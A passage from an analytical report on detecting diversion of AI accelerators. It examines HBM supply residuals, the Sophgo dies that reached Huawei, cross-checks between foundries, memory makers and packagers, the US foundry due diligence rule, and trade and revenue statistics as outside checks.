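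There is other evidence that the stockpiling happened. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had stored enough HBM for at least a year of planned production, mostly from Samsung, and the teardowns of Huawei's processors found older foreign HBM. The residual is consistent with these reports, but no one could have identified the buyer from the residual alone.

It can still help test a claim. In a later analysis, Epoch AI writes that Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks "in the last few months of 2024". At the same size and price per gigabyte, those would have cost $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion. That is roughly the entire fourth-quarter residual or more, which would leave little or nothing for any other untracked buyer. Either some of the stacks arrived before October, or one of the estimates is inaccurate.

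Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones. Its explorer page gives the residual for the fourth quarter of 2024 as about 38% instead of 36%. In many of its simulations, which vary the uncertain inputs, the four designers use more packaging capacity than existed in the first quarter of 2025. The HBM figure for the last quarter of 2025 depends heavily on assumptions about the designers' year-end inventories.

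### A small share of a very large total

The table shows how many accelerators a 1% error in the total supply of each component would represent. It uses the dies per wafer, yields and packages per wafer from the hypothetical quarter. For memory, it assumes 288 GB per accelerator, as in Nvidia's B300, and a price of $15 per gigabyte.

| Component | Estimated supply in 2025 | Used by the four designers | Accelerators in 1% of supply |
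|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $35 billion | 90% | 80,000 |
| CoWoS packaging | 640,000 wafers | 87% | 86,000 |
| Logic, 3 to 5 nm | 3.8 million wafers | 10% | 800,000 |

An error of 1% in the logic total could hide about ten times as many accelerators as the same error in either of the other totals, and the real error is certainly larger than 1%. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of world capacity at 85% to 95%. That range alone means the 2025 total could be anywhere from 3.6 million to 4.1 million wafers. The difference, about 430,000 wafers, is more than the roughly 380,000 that all four designers combined used that year.

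Estimates of TSMC's own output also differ. SemiAnalysis puts TSMC's 2025 shipments of 3 nm wafers at 1,185,000, and Epoch AI's median estimate is 1,278,000. The two are only 8% apart, and Epoch AI reasonably describes them as in the same ballpark, but the difference of 93,000 wafers would be enough for 1.9 million accelerators with dies the size of Blackwell's.

Phones are the main reason that logic wafer totals are a poor check on AI chip counts. Epoch AI thinks that Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers combined, so an ordinary change in Apple's orders could hide many AI dies. Epoch AI puts the designers' share of logic in 2025 at about 10% on one page and about 12% on another, mainly because the second page compares their use with supply from an earlier period. An inspector would gain nothing from choosing between the figures, because neither could reveal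 a missing batch.

Packaging is easier to track because little besides AI chips uses it, but capacity can sit idle. The four designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 83% in the second, after TSMC had expanded it. The remaining 17% was about 26,000 wafers, enough for about 350,000 packages of the size in the hypothetical quarter. Epoch AI thinks gaps like this reflect a mix of idle capacity and work for other customers, but a secret production run of several hundred thousand accelerators would have left the same gap.

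HBM doesn't have this problem, because Epoch AI measures its supply by what the memory makers sold. The total therefore excludes unused production capacity, and every stack counted should have a buyer.

### Dies ordered through Sophgo

TSMC made millions of 7 nm dies that apparently ended up in Huawei's accelerators. These dies could not appear in the logic figures of Epoch AI's dataset, which count only wafers from more advanced processes.

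Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's best-known AI accelerators. A US trade list bars companies from supplying Huawei with goods made with American technology, and TSMC's machines contain such technology. Sophgo, a smaller Chinese chip designer, was not on the list when it ordered a chip from TSMC. That chip matched one inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025), a summary of a Reuters report.

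There are three published estimates of how many dies were involved. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than two million and that Huawei now has them all. According to the South China Morning Post, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million chips of the design Sophgo ordered and that they probably went to Huawei. Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million and say Huawei paid about $500 million for the wafers.

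The price and the number of dies are at least compatible. CSIS estimates that about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer, and the formula for square dies gives 77. At 80 per wafer, 2.9 million dies would take about 36,000 wafers if every die worked, or 52,000 at a yield of 70%. Huawei would have paid about $13,800 per wafer in the first case and $9,700 in the second. Both prices are well below the $17,500 that Epoch AI assumes for a 5 nm wafer, as expected for an older process.

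TSMC's own account of these wafers could have balanced, because the company started them, finished them and shipped them to the customer that ordered them. As in the Super Micro case, the false information was about who would use the goods, which a factory count doesn't check.

Following the dies to the next stage would have been more useful. A packaging plant would have had to report receiving 2.9 million Sophgo dies, and an inspector could then have asked to see the Sophgo processors that contained them. The order itself was also suspicious. TechSpot notes that the AI chip was complex and expensive, and that the buyer was a small company known mostly for its links to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining hardware. Even without any counts, TSMC might have uncovered the scheme by asking why such a company wanted so many AI chips.

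The discovery came from taking a processor apart. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* credits TechInsights and TSMC with uncovering the scheme. TSMC then stopped shipping to Huawei's proxies and began an internal investigation. A teardown needs only one chip and can identify the factory that made it, which a total chip count can't do. But one TSMC die doesn't show how many more there are, so investigators still needed TSMC's shipping records to learn the scale.

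TSMC says it is committed to complying with the law, has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and is cooperating with the US Commerce Department, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei’s chip workaround could cost Apple’s chipmaker over $1 billion*. A press report reposted on SemiWiki says TSMC also cut ties with Sophgo and told US authorities about the orders. Verdict reports that the United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025.

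In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, or $1 billion for transactions worth $500 million. Patel and colleagues wrote that month that TSMC "is being fined" this amount, but Reuters described the fine only as a possibility, and Cao notes that it was unclear how or when the case would end.

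A rule from January 2025 restricts advanced chip production to approved customers. CSIS expects it to block arrangements like Sophgo's, but warns that an approved design company might be tempted to pass chips on to Huawei. The foundry's count would balance in that case too. Patel and colleagues also mention a rumour, which they could not verify, that Huawei was still receiving TSMC wafers through another company. Another 36,000 wafers would be about 1% of Epoch AI's logic total even if they were made on a process it tracks, so public data could neither support nor refute the rumour.

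### Comparing the dies with the memory

The number of logic dies can be checked against the number of HBM stacks. An Ascend 910B has one large logic die and four stacks, and the newer 910C has two dies and eight stacks, so both products use four stacks per die. At that ratio, 2.9 million dies need 11.6 million stacks. Patel and colleagues report 11.4 million stacks from Samsung, which is less than 2% below that figure, and 13 million from all suppliers.

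The match between the die count and the stack count is only weak confirmation, because both come from SemiAnalysis. If the firm overestimated Huawei's production plans, for instance, both numbers could be too high and still match.

The stacks also had other uses. Chinese foundries make Ascend dies too, and these need memory just as TSMC's do. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei, or 10.4 million, enough for 2.6 million dies. If CSIS's officials were right and TSMC made only a little over two million dies, those would need about eight million stacks, and the other 2.4 million could have gone with Chinese dies. The memory count is therefore consistent with either estimate of TSMC's dies and can't be used to choose between them.

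Sources disagree even on the conversion factor, the number of compute dies in each 910C. CSIS and Epoch AI both give two, while Tom's Hardware maintains that the chip has only one and has nothing to do with TSMC. The claim about TSMC can't be right for every 910C, because the dies in the TechInsights teardowns came from TSMC, as Bloomberg Government reported. If each 910C had only one die, 2.9 million dies would be enough for 2.9 million chips instead of 1.45 million, and the number of memory stacks needed would double to 23.2 million. Requiring designers to declare their conversion factors would settle the question.

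Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. At that rate, and with two dies in each 910C, 2.9 million dies would produce about 1.09 million finished chips.

In 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much of the foreign memory Huawei had left. The balance below uses its assumptions, converted from gigabytes into stacks, with a packaging yield of 80%.

| Entry | HBM stacks |
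|---|---|
| Bought by Chinese companies before the controls | 13.0 million |
| Share that went to Huawei (80%) | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs | −1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs | −6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

After the same packaging losses, 2.8 million stacks would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs. This calculation has the form of a stage balance, but nobody has counted the closing stock. That figure is whatever the other lines leave over, so the balance always closes and can't reveal anything missing. The estimate is also sensitive to the assumptions. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, it would have had 1.5 million left, enough for 150,000 accelerators. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues started from the same 13 million stacks and expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year.

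Samsung and SK Hynix both say they stopped doing business with Huawei once the restrictions on it took effect, according to the report on SemiWiki. That could be true even though Huawei's processors contain their memory. Patel and colleagues say Samsung sold memory stacks to Chinese customers who passed them on to Huawei. If so, Samsung's books would balance for the same reason as TSMC's, since every stack would have gone to the customer named on the invoice.

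### How large a diversion outsiders could detect

Epoch AI's own error estimates allow a rough calculation of the standard error of the HBM residual. Its central estimate leaves a residual of 10% of supply, and it gives a probability of about 5% that its estimate of the four designers' use in 2025 exceeds the whole supply. If the errors are normally distributed, a residual of zero is 1.645 standard errors below the central estimate, so one standard error is about 6% of supply, or $2.1 billion.

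The smallest diversion that outsiders could reliably detect is about $7 billion of HBM, using a threshold of 3.29 standard errors. That much HBM would supply roughly 1.6 million accelerators with as much memory as a B300, which is 400 times the target of about 4,000 Blackwell processors.

This is still optimistic, because it assumes analysts know how much HBM the residual would contain without diversion. They would need to know how much Meta, Microsoft and every other untracked designer had bought.

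The December 2024 shipments would have been hard to detect by this standard. If the annual error was also 6% in 2024, when the market was worth $18 billion, the residual would have had to exceed its expected value by about $1.8 billion to set off an alarm. Samsung's seven million stacks were worth at most $1.7 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, so they probably would not have set off an alarm on their own.

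Memory makers could remove much of this error by reporting how many stacks they sold and to whom. Analysts would no longer have to infer supply from revenue, prices and market shares, and they could see what untracked designers bought. Analysts would still have to estimate how many stacks Nvidia and the others had used, since published inventories don't separate memory from other parts.

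## Which stages must report, and how independent they must be

If memory makers reported their sales, inspectors could detect much smaller diversions than outsiders can now. But two reports are a check on each other only if whoever falsifies one can't also falsify the other. A packaging plant that hides accelerators can't alter another company's sales records, but it might get a false figure from a foundry with the same owner.

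### One owner with two sets of books

In the hypothetical quarter, a foundry supplied 868,000 good dies, and a packaging plant started 434,000 packages with two dies in each. Suppose one company owns both and tries to hide 10,000 of the packages by leaving 20,000 dies out of each set of books.

| Count | True number | Reported number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good dies shipped | 868,000 | 848,000 | Owner |
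| Good dies received | 868,000 | 848,000 | Owner |
| Packages started | 434,000 | 424,000 | Owner |
| HBM stacks shipped | 3,472,000 | 3,472,000 | Memory maker |

The number of dies shipped matches the number received, and the declared yield falls too little to raise an alarm. Only the memory maker's figure exposes the owner, because it includes 80,000 more stacks than 424,000 packages need.

If the foundry and the packaging plant had separate owners, the plant would report receiving 20,000 more dies than the foundry said it had shipped. A dishonest foundry would therefore need a plant willing to conceal the extra dies.

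The owner's two reports are still worth collecting, because an employee who steals may be able to change only one of them. A warehouse manager who steals dies from the packaging plant can't usually edit the foundry's shipping records. How independent the reports must be depends on who might be cheating. Reports from separate departments may be enough to catch an employee, but catching a company requires a report from another company, and catching a government requires one from an organization outside that government's control.

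### Owners, governments and customers

TSMC makes the logic dies for nearly all advanced accelerators and packages many of them in its own CoWoS plants, so it would often be checking its own figures. SK Hynix and Micron supply memory as separate companies, so their counts could provide an outside check. Samsung makes both logic dies and HBM. If it packaged its own dies with its own memory, no other company would count anything until the accelerators reached a server assembler.

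| Reporters | Separate owners? | Separate governments? | Shared commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's foundries and its packaging plants | No | Only for wafers from Arizona | Same company |
| Samsung's foundry and its memory business | No | Not where both operate in South Korea | Same company |
| TSMC's packaging plants and SK Hynix | Yes | Yes | Both profit from accelerator sales |
| TSMC's packaging plants and Micron's plants in Taiwan | Yes | Partly | Both profit from accelerator sales |
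| TSMC's Arizona foundry and Amkor's Arizona plant, from 2028 | Yes | No | TSMC is Amkor's customer |
| SMIC and CXMT, in China | Yes | No | Both supply Huawei |

The location of a plant matters as well as the nationality of its owner. Taiwan's government could in principle order TSMC and Micron's plants in Taiwan to report the same false numbers, but it would have more trouble changing the sales records at Micron's American headquarters.

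Companies with different owners and governments can still have a common reason to lie. A buyer and a seller usually check each other's figures well, because the buyer doesn't want to pay for parts it never received. That check fails if both profit from an undeclared sale, or if the buyer is part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. Amkor will have a different conflict of interest in Arizona, because an honest report could embarrass the company that has promised it ten years of work.

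For a large memory maker, though, hiding the 80,000 stacks in the example is probably not worth the risk. At 24 GB per stack and $15 per gigabyte, they would sell for about $29 million, less than 0.1% of the roughly $35 billion that Epoch AI estimates companies spent on HBM in 2025. The company would be risking its whole export business for that sale, and it would have to disguise the payment in its accounts. A government order could change its decision.

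All three memory makers have to report, because a cheater needs stacks from only one of them and can choose the one most likely to cooperate. The memory makers and the packaging plants should each send their figures directly to the inspectors. Otherwise, a plant could see the memory maker's number first and adjust its own to match.

### Which reports expose which evasions

The table assumes that the company responsible for each evasion lies and that everyone else reports honestly.

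| Evasion | Foundry | Memory makers | Packaging plant | Server assembler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared wafers | No | Yes, if the dies go into packages with reported HBM | Yes, if it receives the dies | Yes, if it receives unregistered accelerators |
| Good dies recorded as failed | Only through test logs and retests | Yes, if the dies go into packages with reported HBM | Yes, if it receives the dies | Yes, if it receives unregistered accelerators |
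| Good packages recorded as failed | No | No | Only through its scrap store | Yes, if it receives a package listed as scrap |
| Servers sent to a false destination | No | No | No | Only by comparison with a data centre's records |
| Parallel chain inside one state | No | Only if the chain uses imported HBM | No | No |

Memory makers are the most useful reporters for undeclared wafers and false die rejects, because the new owner of the dies still needs to get HBM for them. But their reports don't help when a plant records good packages as failed, because the plant did mount the stacks, and those in its good and failed packages add up to the number it received. The "yes" in the last column of that row isn't very reassuring either, because a thief would avoid selling the packages to an assembler that reports serial numbers. Inspectors would mostly have to rely on counting and retesting the scrap.

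No factory can expose a false destination without a data centre's records.

A parallel chain is a set of secret factories, or secret lines within declared factories, that supply only one another. Its goods never enter an honest company's books, so more reports from the declared chain won't reveal it.

### The smallest useful set

An inspector can work out which reporters are essential by starting with all of them and asking what would be lost without each one.

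Without the foundries' reports, inspectors would lose the balance based on die yield. In the hypothetical quarter, that balance could reliably detect only diversions of about 39,000 accelerators or more, while the HBM balance could detect diversions as small as 7,100. So for accelerators with HBM, the foundries' reports are mainly a backup in case a memory maker lies.

If the memory makers didn't report, the best remaining check on TSMC's packaging plants would be TSMC's own foundries. If the packaging plants didn't report, inspectors could still compare the memory stacks shipped with the accelerators that assemblers received, but nobody could tell how many of the 17,360 packages lost in the example had really failed.

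Inspectors can detect missing accelerators without reports from server assemblers if packaging plants list the serial number of every accelerator they ship. Inspectors can then compare those lists directly with the data centres' lists. The comparison would not show whether an accelerator disappeared at the assembler, at a reseller or in transit.

For accelerators with HBM, the smallest set of organisations that would have to report is therefore all the memory makers, every plant that packages HBM, and the data centres. Inspectors could use the memory makers' customer lists to identify the packaging plants. Distributors would also have to report wherever they buy the memory before it reaches a packaging plant, as in the alleged trade through CoAsia. The data centres are by far the largest group and the hardest to cover completely.

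### Accelerators without HBM

Huawei's newest accelerators weaken the case for relying on memory makers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, and that 750,000 of them will be Ascend 950PRs, which probably have no HBM. In a purported picture of the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM. It appears to be more like LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type, though Epoch AI can't rule out a custom design between the two.

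The 950PR has the same compute die as the 950DT, which is about half as fast as an H100. At that speed, 750,000 950PR chips would amount to about 380,000 H100-equivalents, which is 38 times the target quantity of 10,000 and 43% of the computing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year, and an HBM balance would miss all of it.

Nvidia also sells a processor without HBM, the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, and Epoch AI considers its specifications similar to the 950PR's. It would take about seven 950PRs to match the peak speed of one B300 at 4-bit precision. Because their memory is slower, these chips are better suited to processing an AI model's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation per byte of data, than to generating the answer.

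A violator who avoided HBM would lose performance but could still build a large hidden system. Packaging plants would still handle these chips. Memory makers could report their LPDDR sales too, but so much LPDDR goes into phones and laptops that inspectors would learn little from the total. For accelerators without HBM, foundries therefore have to join the smallest set of stages that must report, even though yield is uncertain. If the foundry also packages the dies, inspectors need a check that doesn't come from any of the companies making the chip.

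### When one government can direct every stage

China is building a complete domestic supply chain. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes logic dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, and XMC, a smaller company, supply HBM. China also has large, experienced packaging firms, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. Because these are separate companies, comparing their reports could expose a dishonest manager at any one of them, but not a government that told all of them what to write.

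About 20,000 Ascend 950s, or 1.3% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, would reach the target of 10,000 H100-equivalents. If SMIC, the memory makers, the packagers and the assemblers all reduced every figure by 1.3%, each balance would still close, the yields would look normal, and every package would have the right number of dies and stacks. Better statistics couldn't detect the diversion, because the reported figures would all be consistent with each other.

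Until recently, foreign companies had records of many of the parts in Huawei's AI chips. The Ascend 910C contained TSMC dies and Korean memory. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 accelerators use foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Together, these are about a third of Huawei's output. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but it expects the stockpile to run out this year.

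Epoch AI also cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT's monthly wafer starts for HBM will rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Foreign memory makers' records would then cover a smaller share of China's supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. That would be roughly 1% of Nvidia's output and might not matter much in a commercial race, but a treaty's inspectors would have to worry about a violation of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is only 1% of Huawei's output.

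### Suppliers, resident inspectors and machine monitors

One alternative is to ask the foreign companies that sell equipment to Chinese factories. Epoch AI lists several that make tools for stacking chips, including DISCO, a Japanese company whose machines thin and cut memory wafers, and Besi, a Dutch company whose machines bond dies to wafers. Many of these tools are outside American export controls, so the sellers should have ordinary invoices and delivery addresses.

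Machines are easier to account for than dies, because there are fewer of them and each has a serial number. If foreign suppliers sold 100 bonding machines to a country and only 92 were in declared factories, inspectors could ask where the other eight were. This might reveal a secret factory that no chip balance would show. It wouldn't reveal how many accelerators the factory had made, and it wouldn't work for machines from domestic suppliers. In March 2026, the Chinese company Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder, a machine that joins chips through their copper contacts.

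Equipment makers could also lose business by reporting. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from about 27% in the first two quarters. A company with that much Chinese business might hesitate to tell inspectors that a customer's factory was missing from the declaration. A legal duty to report every sale would help, because the company wouldn't have to decide which sales looked suspicious.

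Material suppliers could report too. Baker suggests a similar check, tracking factories' purchases. But a foundry buys blank wafers and chemicals for every kind of chip it makes, so a hidden batch of accelerators could easily go unnoticed among the purchases for phone chips, as it can in the public wafer totals. Materials used only in advanced packaging would be more informative.

Resident inspectors, who work permanently at a plant, would be a more direct check. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues supports separate verification efforts by the United States and China, and initially gives inspectors continuing physical access to chips in monitored data centres. A similar arrangement could put foreign inspectors in packaging plants. The plant in the example starts nearly 4,800 packages a day, too many to examine individually, but inspectors could count trays, test random packages and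 watch what leaves the building. But they would see only the plants that the state had declared.

Production monitors could keep counting when no inspector is watching. In the example, a machine places two dies and eight HBM stacks in each package, or ten parts in all. The 434,000 packages would require 4.34 million placements, and 10,000 secret packages would add 100,000. But the count would also include legitimate repeats. If the machine had to place 1% of the parts twice, the 43,400 extra placements would look like 4,340 more packages.

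The factory could also tamper with a monitor or use a machine without one. Inspectors would need the equipment suppliers' sales records to know how many machines should have monitors, and access to the plant to check that nobody had bypassed them. None of these measures fully replaces independent companies, but together they would make it harder for a government to falsify the whole chain, because it would have to hide machines and deceive foreign staff as well as change numbers in its own companies' books.

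### The American foundry rule

In some cases, American law already requires companies at one stage to vouch for what companies at another stage say. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, took effect in January 2025. When a foundry or packager wants to export an advanced logic chip, meaning one made on a 16/14 nm process or below or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, BIS presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip.

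As originally written, the rule allowed three ways to overcome this presumption. First, the chip's designer could be approved by BIS or qualify as "authorized". Second, the foundry could package the chip itself outside China and other restricted countries. Third, an approved packager could package it. In the second and third cases, the company that packaged the chip also had to attest that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

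The packager estimates a package's transistor count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding the dies together. TSMC's N3P process fits about 224 million per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, so a 100 mm² die would have 22.4 billion. A package with two such dies would have 44.8 billion and exceed the limit. The foundry can't tell from the wafer whether the dies will be packaged singly or in pairs, so it needs the packager to report this.

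The BIS rule follows some of the same principles as chip accounts. BIS decided that a customer's word wasn't enough. It also barred companies headquartered in China from its approved lists, because they might be pressured to give foundries false information. It considered designers in Taiwan and certain other places less risky, partly because those places share the American government's interest in preventing diversion. A Chinese inspector might see that shared interest as a reason to distrust those designers.

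However, the rule leaves large gaps in the count of chips. Packagers attest to the kind of chip they have made, but not the number. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are all on the original list of 24 approved packagers, and a foundry may also attest to chips it packages itself. Foundries report quantities to BIS only for authorized designers that BIS hasn't approved. The quarterly reports therefore omit Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Alphabet, which are all approved and together used about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025. BIS could fill much of this gap by asking approved packagers to report how many packages they make for every designer.

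According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the rule was still in effect in mid-2026, when BIS had already stopped enforcing the separate AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved one of the rule's deadlines from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer can count as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days.

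A new interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it keeps the presumption but gives foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome it when the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the change more broadly, as a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips from all such designers. The two accounts leave it unclear how often a packager's attestation is still enough.

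In South Korea, 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the United States had cut back the fast track for approved packagers to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. An honest packager can estimate the transistor count correctly without knowing who is behind the order, just as TSMC could count Sophgo's dies correctly. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

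## Using trade statistics and company revenue as outside checks

The American foundry rule yields few chip counts, but customs offices record the value of nearly every shipment that crosses a border. Both sides usually record the same trade, so Taiwan's exports to Malaysia also appear in Malaysia's import figures. Statisticians call these paired figures mirror statistics. An inspector can compare them without data from the chip companies, and a government that falsified its own figures would risk a mismatch with the other government's.

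The exporting and importing countries' figures rarely match exactly, even when everyone is honest. Most countries value exports as they leave, but add freight and insurance to the value of imports. This difference matters less for AI servers than for cheap, heavy goods. A server with eight accelerators weighs about 130 kg, so at an assumed $10 per kilogram, air freight adds $1,300, less than half a percent of a $281,000 server. Freight also makes the import figure larger, so it can't be the reason if Malaysia's figure is smaller than Taiwan's.

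Indirect routes cause bigger differences between export and import records. Suppose a Taiwanese company sells servers to a distributor in Singapore, which sells them to a data centre in Malaysia. Taiwan records an export to Singapore, but Malaysia may record an import from Taiwan, because many customs offices record imports by country of origin. Some chips also cross several borders before anyone installs them. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that an accelerator may make more than one trip for testing, and that some go from Taiwan to test facilities in Vietnam. Adding up every country's imports would therefore count some accelerators more than once.

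Checking a country's imports against Taiwan's exports requires figures from Taiwan's own government. According to GTAIC's *Taiwan Foreign Trade*, a commercial compilation, the United Nations trade database files Taiwan's figures under a code that also covers other territories in Asia. GTAIC therefore uses the imports reported by Taiwan's trading partners in place of Taiwan's exports. An inspector who checked Malaysia's imports against that substitute would be comparing Malaysia's figures with themselves.

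### Customs codes

Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits of a code mean the same thing in every participating country. The table shows which codes usually cover AI hardware. The World Trade Organization (WTO) describes 8471.50 as "processing units" for data-processing machines and 8473.30 as their parts and accessories.

| Code | AI hardware | Other goods under the same code |
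|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Servers | Ordinary servers and other computers |
| 8473.30 | Accelerator boards | Other computer parts |
| 8542.31 | Loose accelerators | Processors for phones, cars and PCs |
| 8542.32 | HBM stacks | All other memory chips |

Public trade data doesn't always separate AI servers from other computers. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* found that Taiwan's trade database gave totals only for the four-digit heading 8471, which covers everything from cheap laptops to AI servers.

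The exporter also chooses the code, and may choose the wrong one, by mistake or deliberately. In October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 AI servers allegedly declared as electronic components, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*.

Governments could make customs codes more useful by adding digits, since countries may subdivide a six-digit code. If Taiwan and Malaysia agreed on a separate code for accelerators and the servers that contain them, and asked exporters to state the number of accelerators, inspectors wouldn't have to guess how much of the total was laptops.

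### A comparison for April 2025

Taiwan recorded $2.74 billion in exports of GPUs (graphics processors, which include Nvidia's accelerators) to Malaysia in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. Notebookcheck's *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny* puts the total for January to April at $6.45 billion, 32% more than in all of 2024. Both articles call these Malaysian imports, but the figures come from Taiwan, so a cross-check also needs Malaysia's import records. TrendForce (2025) cites a report that the processors' final destination is unclear.

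Suppose Malaysia recorded $2.4 billion of imports from Taiwan under the same codes (an invented figure). That is $340 million less than the exports Taiwan recorded. Subtracting an assumed 1% for freight and insurance from Malaysia's figure widens the gap to about $364 million.

Timing could explain some of that. If goods take three days to arrive and clear customs, April's imports include exports from the last three days of March but not from the last three days of April. If trade were steady, these would cancel out. But Taiwan's exports averaged about $44 million a day in February and March and $91 million a day in April, so a three-day delay would account for about $140 million, leaving roughly $220 million.

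The next step is to convert dollars into a number of accelerators. The news outlet The Information alleged that a smuggling network moved about 240,000 accelerators worth at least $7.5 billion, or about $31,000 each, though Reuters couldn't verify this. The 30 servers seized in Malaysia were worth about $12.1 million, or about $50,000 per accelerator if each server held eight. At those prices, $220 million would buy between 4,400 and 7,000 accelerators.

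| Assumed delay | Unexplained value | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| None | $364 million | 7,200 to 11,600 |
| Three days | $220 million | 4,400 to 7,000 |
| Five days | $130 million | 2,600 to 4,200 |

The true uncertainty is wider, because some of the missing value could be ordinary graphics cards. The target of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4,000 Blackwell processors, falls within the range, so the comparison couldn't show whether a diversion that large had happened. Using four months of data instead of one would reduce the timing problem, because only the delays at the start and end of the period matter, but it wouldn't correct for the two countries consistently using different codes.

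A perfect match wouldn't rule out diversion either, because a buyer could import servers into Malaysia honestly and then smuggle them to China. The inspector could subtract Malaysia's re-exports from its imports to calculate how many servers should still be there, but that total would still include any servers a smuggler mislabeled on the way out.

An extra $220 million of smuggled servers would also be hard to notice in Malaysia's overall re-exports. According to the Department of Statistics Malaysia (2025), re-exports of all goods reached RM29.8 billion in November 2025, or 22% of total exports. That was 40.3% more than a year earlier, an increase of about $2 billion.

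### Records of single shipments

Records of individual shipments are more useful because they may name the buyer and the product. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit funded mostly by the US government, searched such records for restricted chips. It found $13.4 million of Nvidia processors that had travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Some of the high-value records had no figures for cost, insurance, weight or freight, and listed suspiciously round import values.

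C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips, because it counted only chips that documents explicitly mentioned. The $13.4 million is about 0.5% of the value of the GPUs that Taiwan recorded sending to Malaysia in April 2025 alone. Searching by product name can identify suspicious companies, but it can't establish the total number of diverted chips.

Inspectors can also use shipping records to check what a company says about its customers. Nvidia says that by the summer of 2025 it had put Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, on a list of firms it would not do business with. A New York Times investigation, carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, cites records of more than $800 million worth of equipment with Nvidia chips being shipped to Megaspeed over roughly the next eight months. At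 the prices above, that would be about 16,000 to 26,000 accelerators. The New York Times concludes that Nvidia at times flouted its own list. An inspector would also want to know who sold each shipment, since server makers and resellers could have supplied some of the equipment.

### Revenue by region

In its annual report for the year that ended on 25 January 2026, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters. It warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere.

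Direct customers headquartered in the United States accounted for $149.6 billion of Nvidia's revenue, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). That is about 69% of the total, but it doesn't mean that 69% of the accelerators are in the United States, because an accelerator that Dell or Super Micro buys counts as American even if the finished server goes to Malaysia. Some buyers in the United States also have foreign owners. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes an investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States selling or leasing advanced AI chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

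Nvidia adopted the headquarters method in the third quarter of that financial year. Its previous annual report assigned revenue by the customer's billing location, although TheEnergyMag calls the earlier basis "shipping destination". The difference between billing and shipping locations matters most for Singapore. Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* lists $23.68 billion of Nvidia's revenue there in the year to January 2025, or 18% of its total. Nvidia said in its annual report that customers centralised invoicing in Singapore and that shipments there were less than 2% of revenue.

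Billing therefore overstated deliveries to Singapore at least ninefold, and at least $21 billion worth of products went elsewhere. An inspector who treated billing as deliveries would have searched Singapore for hundreds of thousands of accelerators that never went there. The headquarters method avoids this error, but it also hides how much of the trade was invoiced through Singapore.

Worldwide revenue is a better check than regional revenue. If Nvidia left large sales out of its reports to inspectors, it would also have to hide the money from its auditors and the tax authorities, or explain why its revenue was too high for the chips it had declared.

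### Deliveries and known owners

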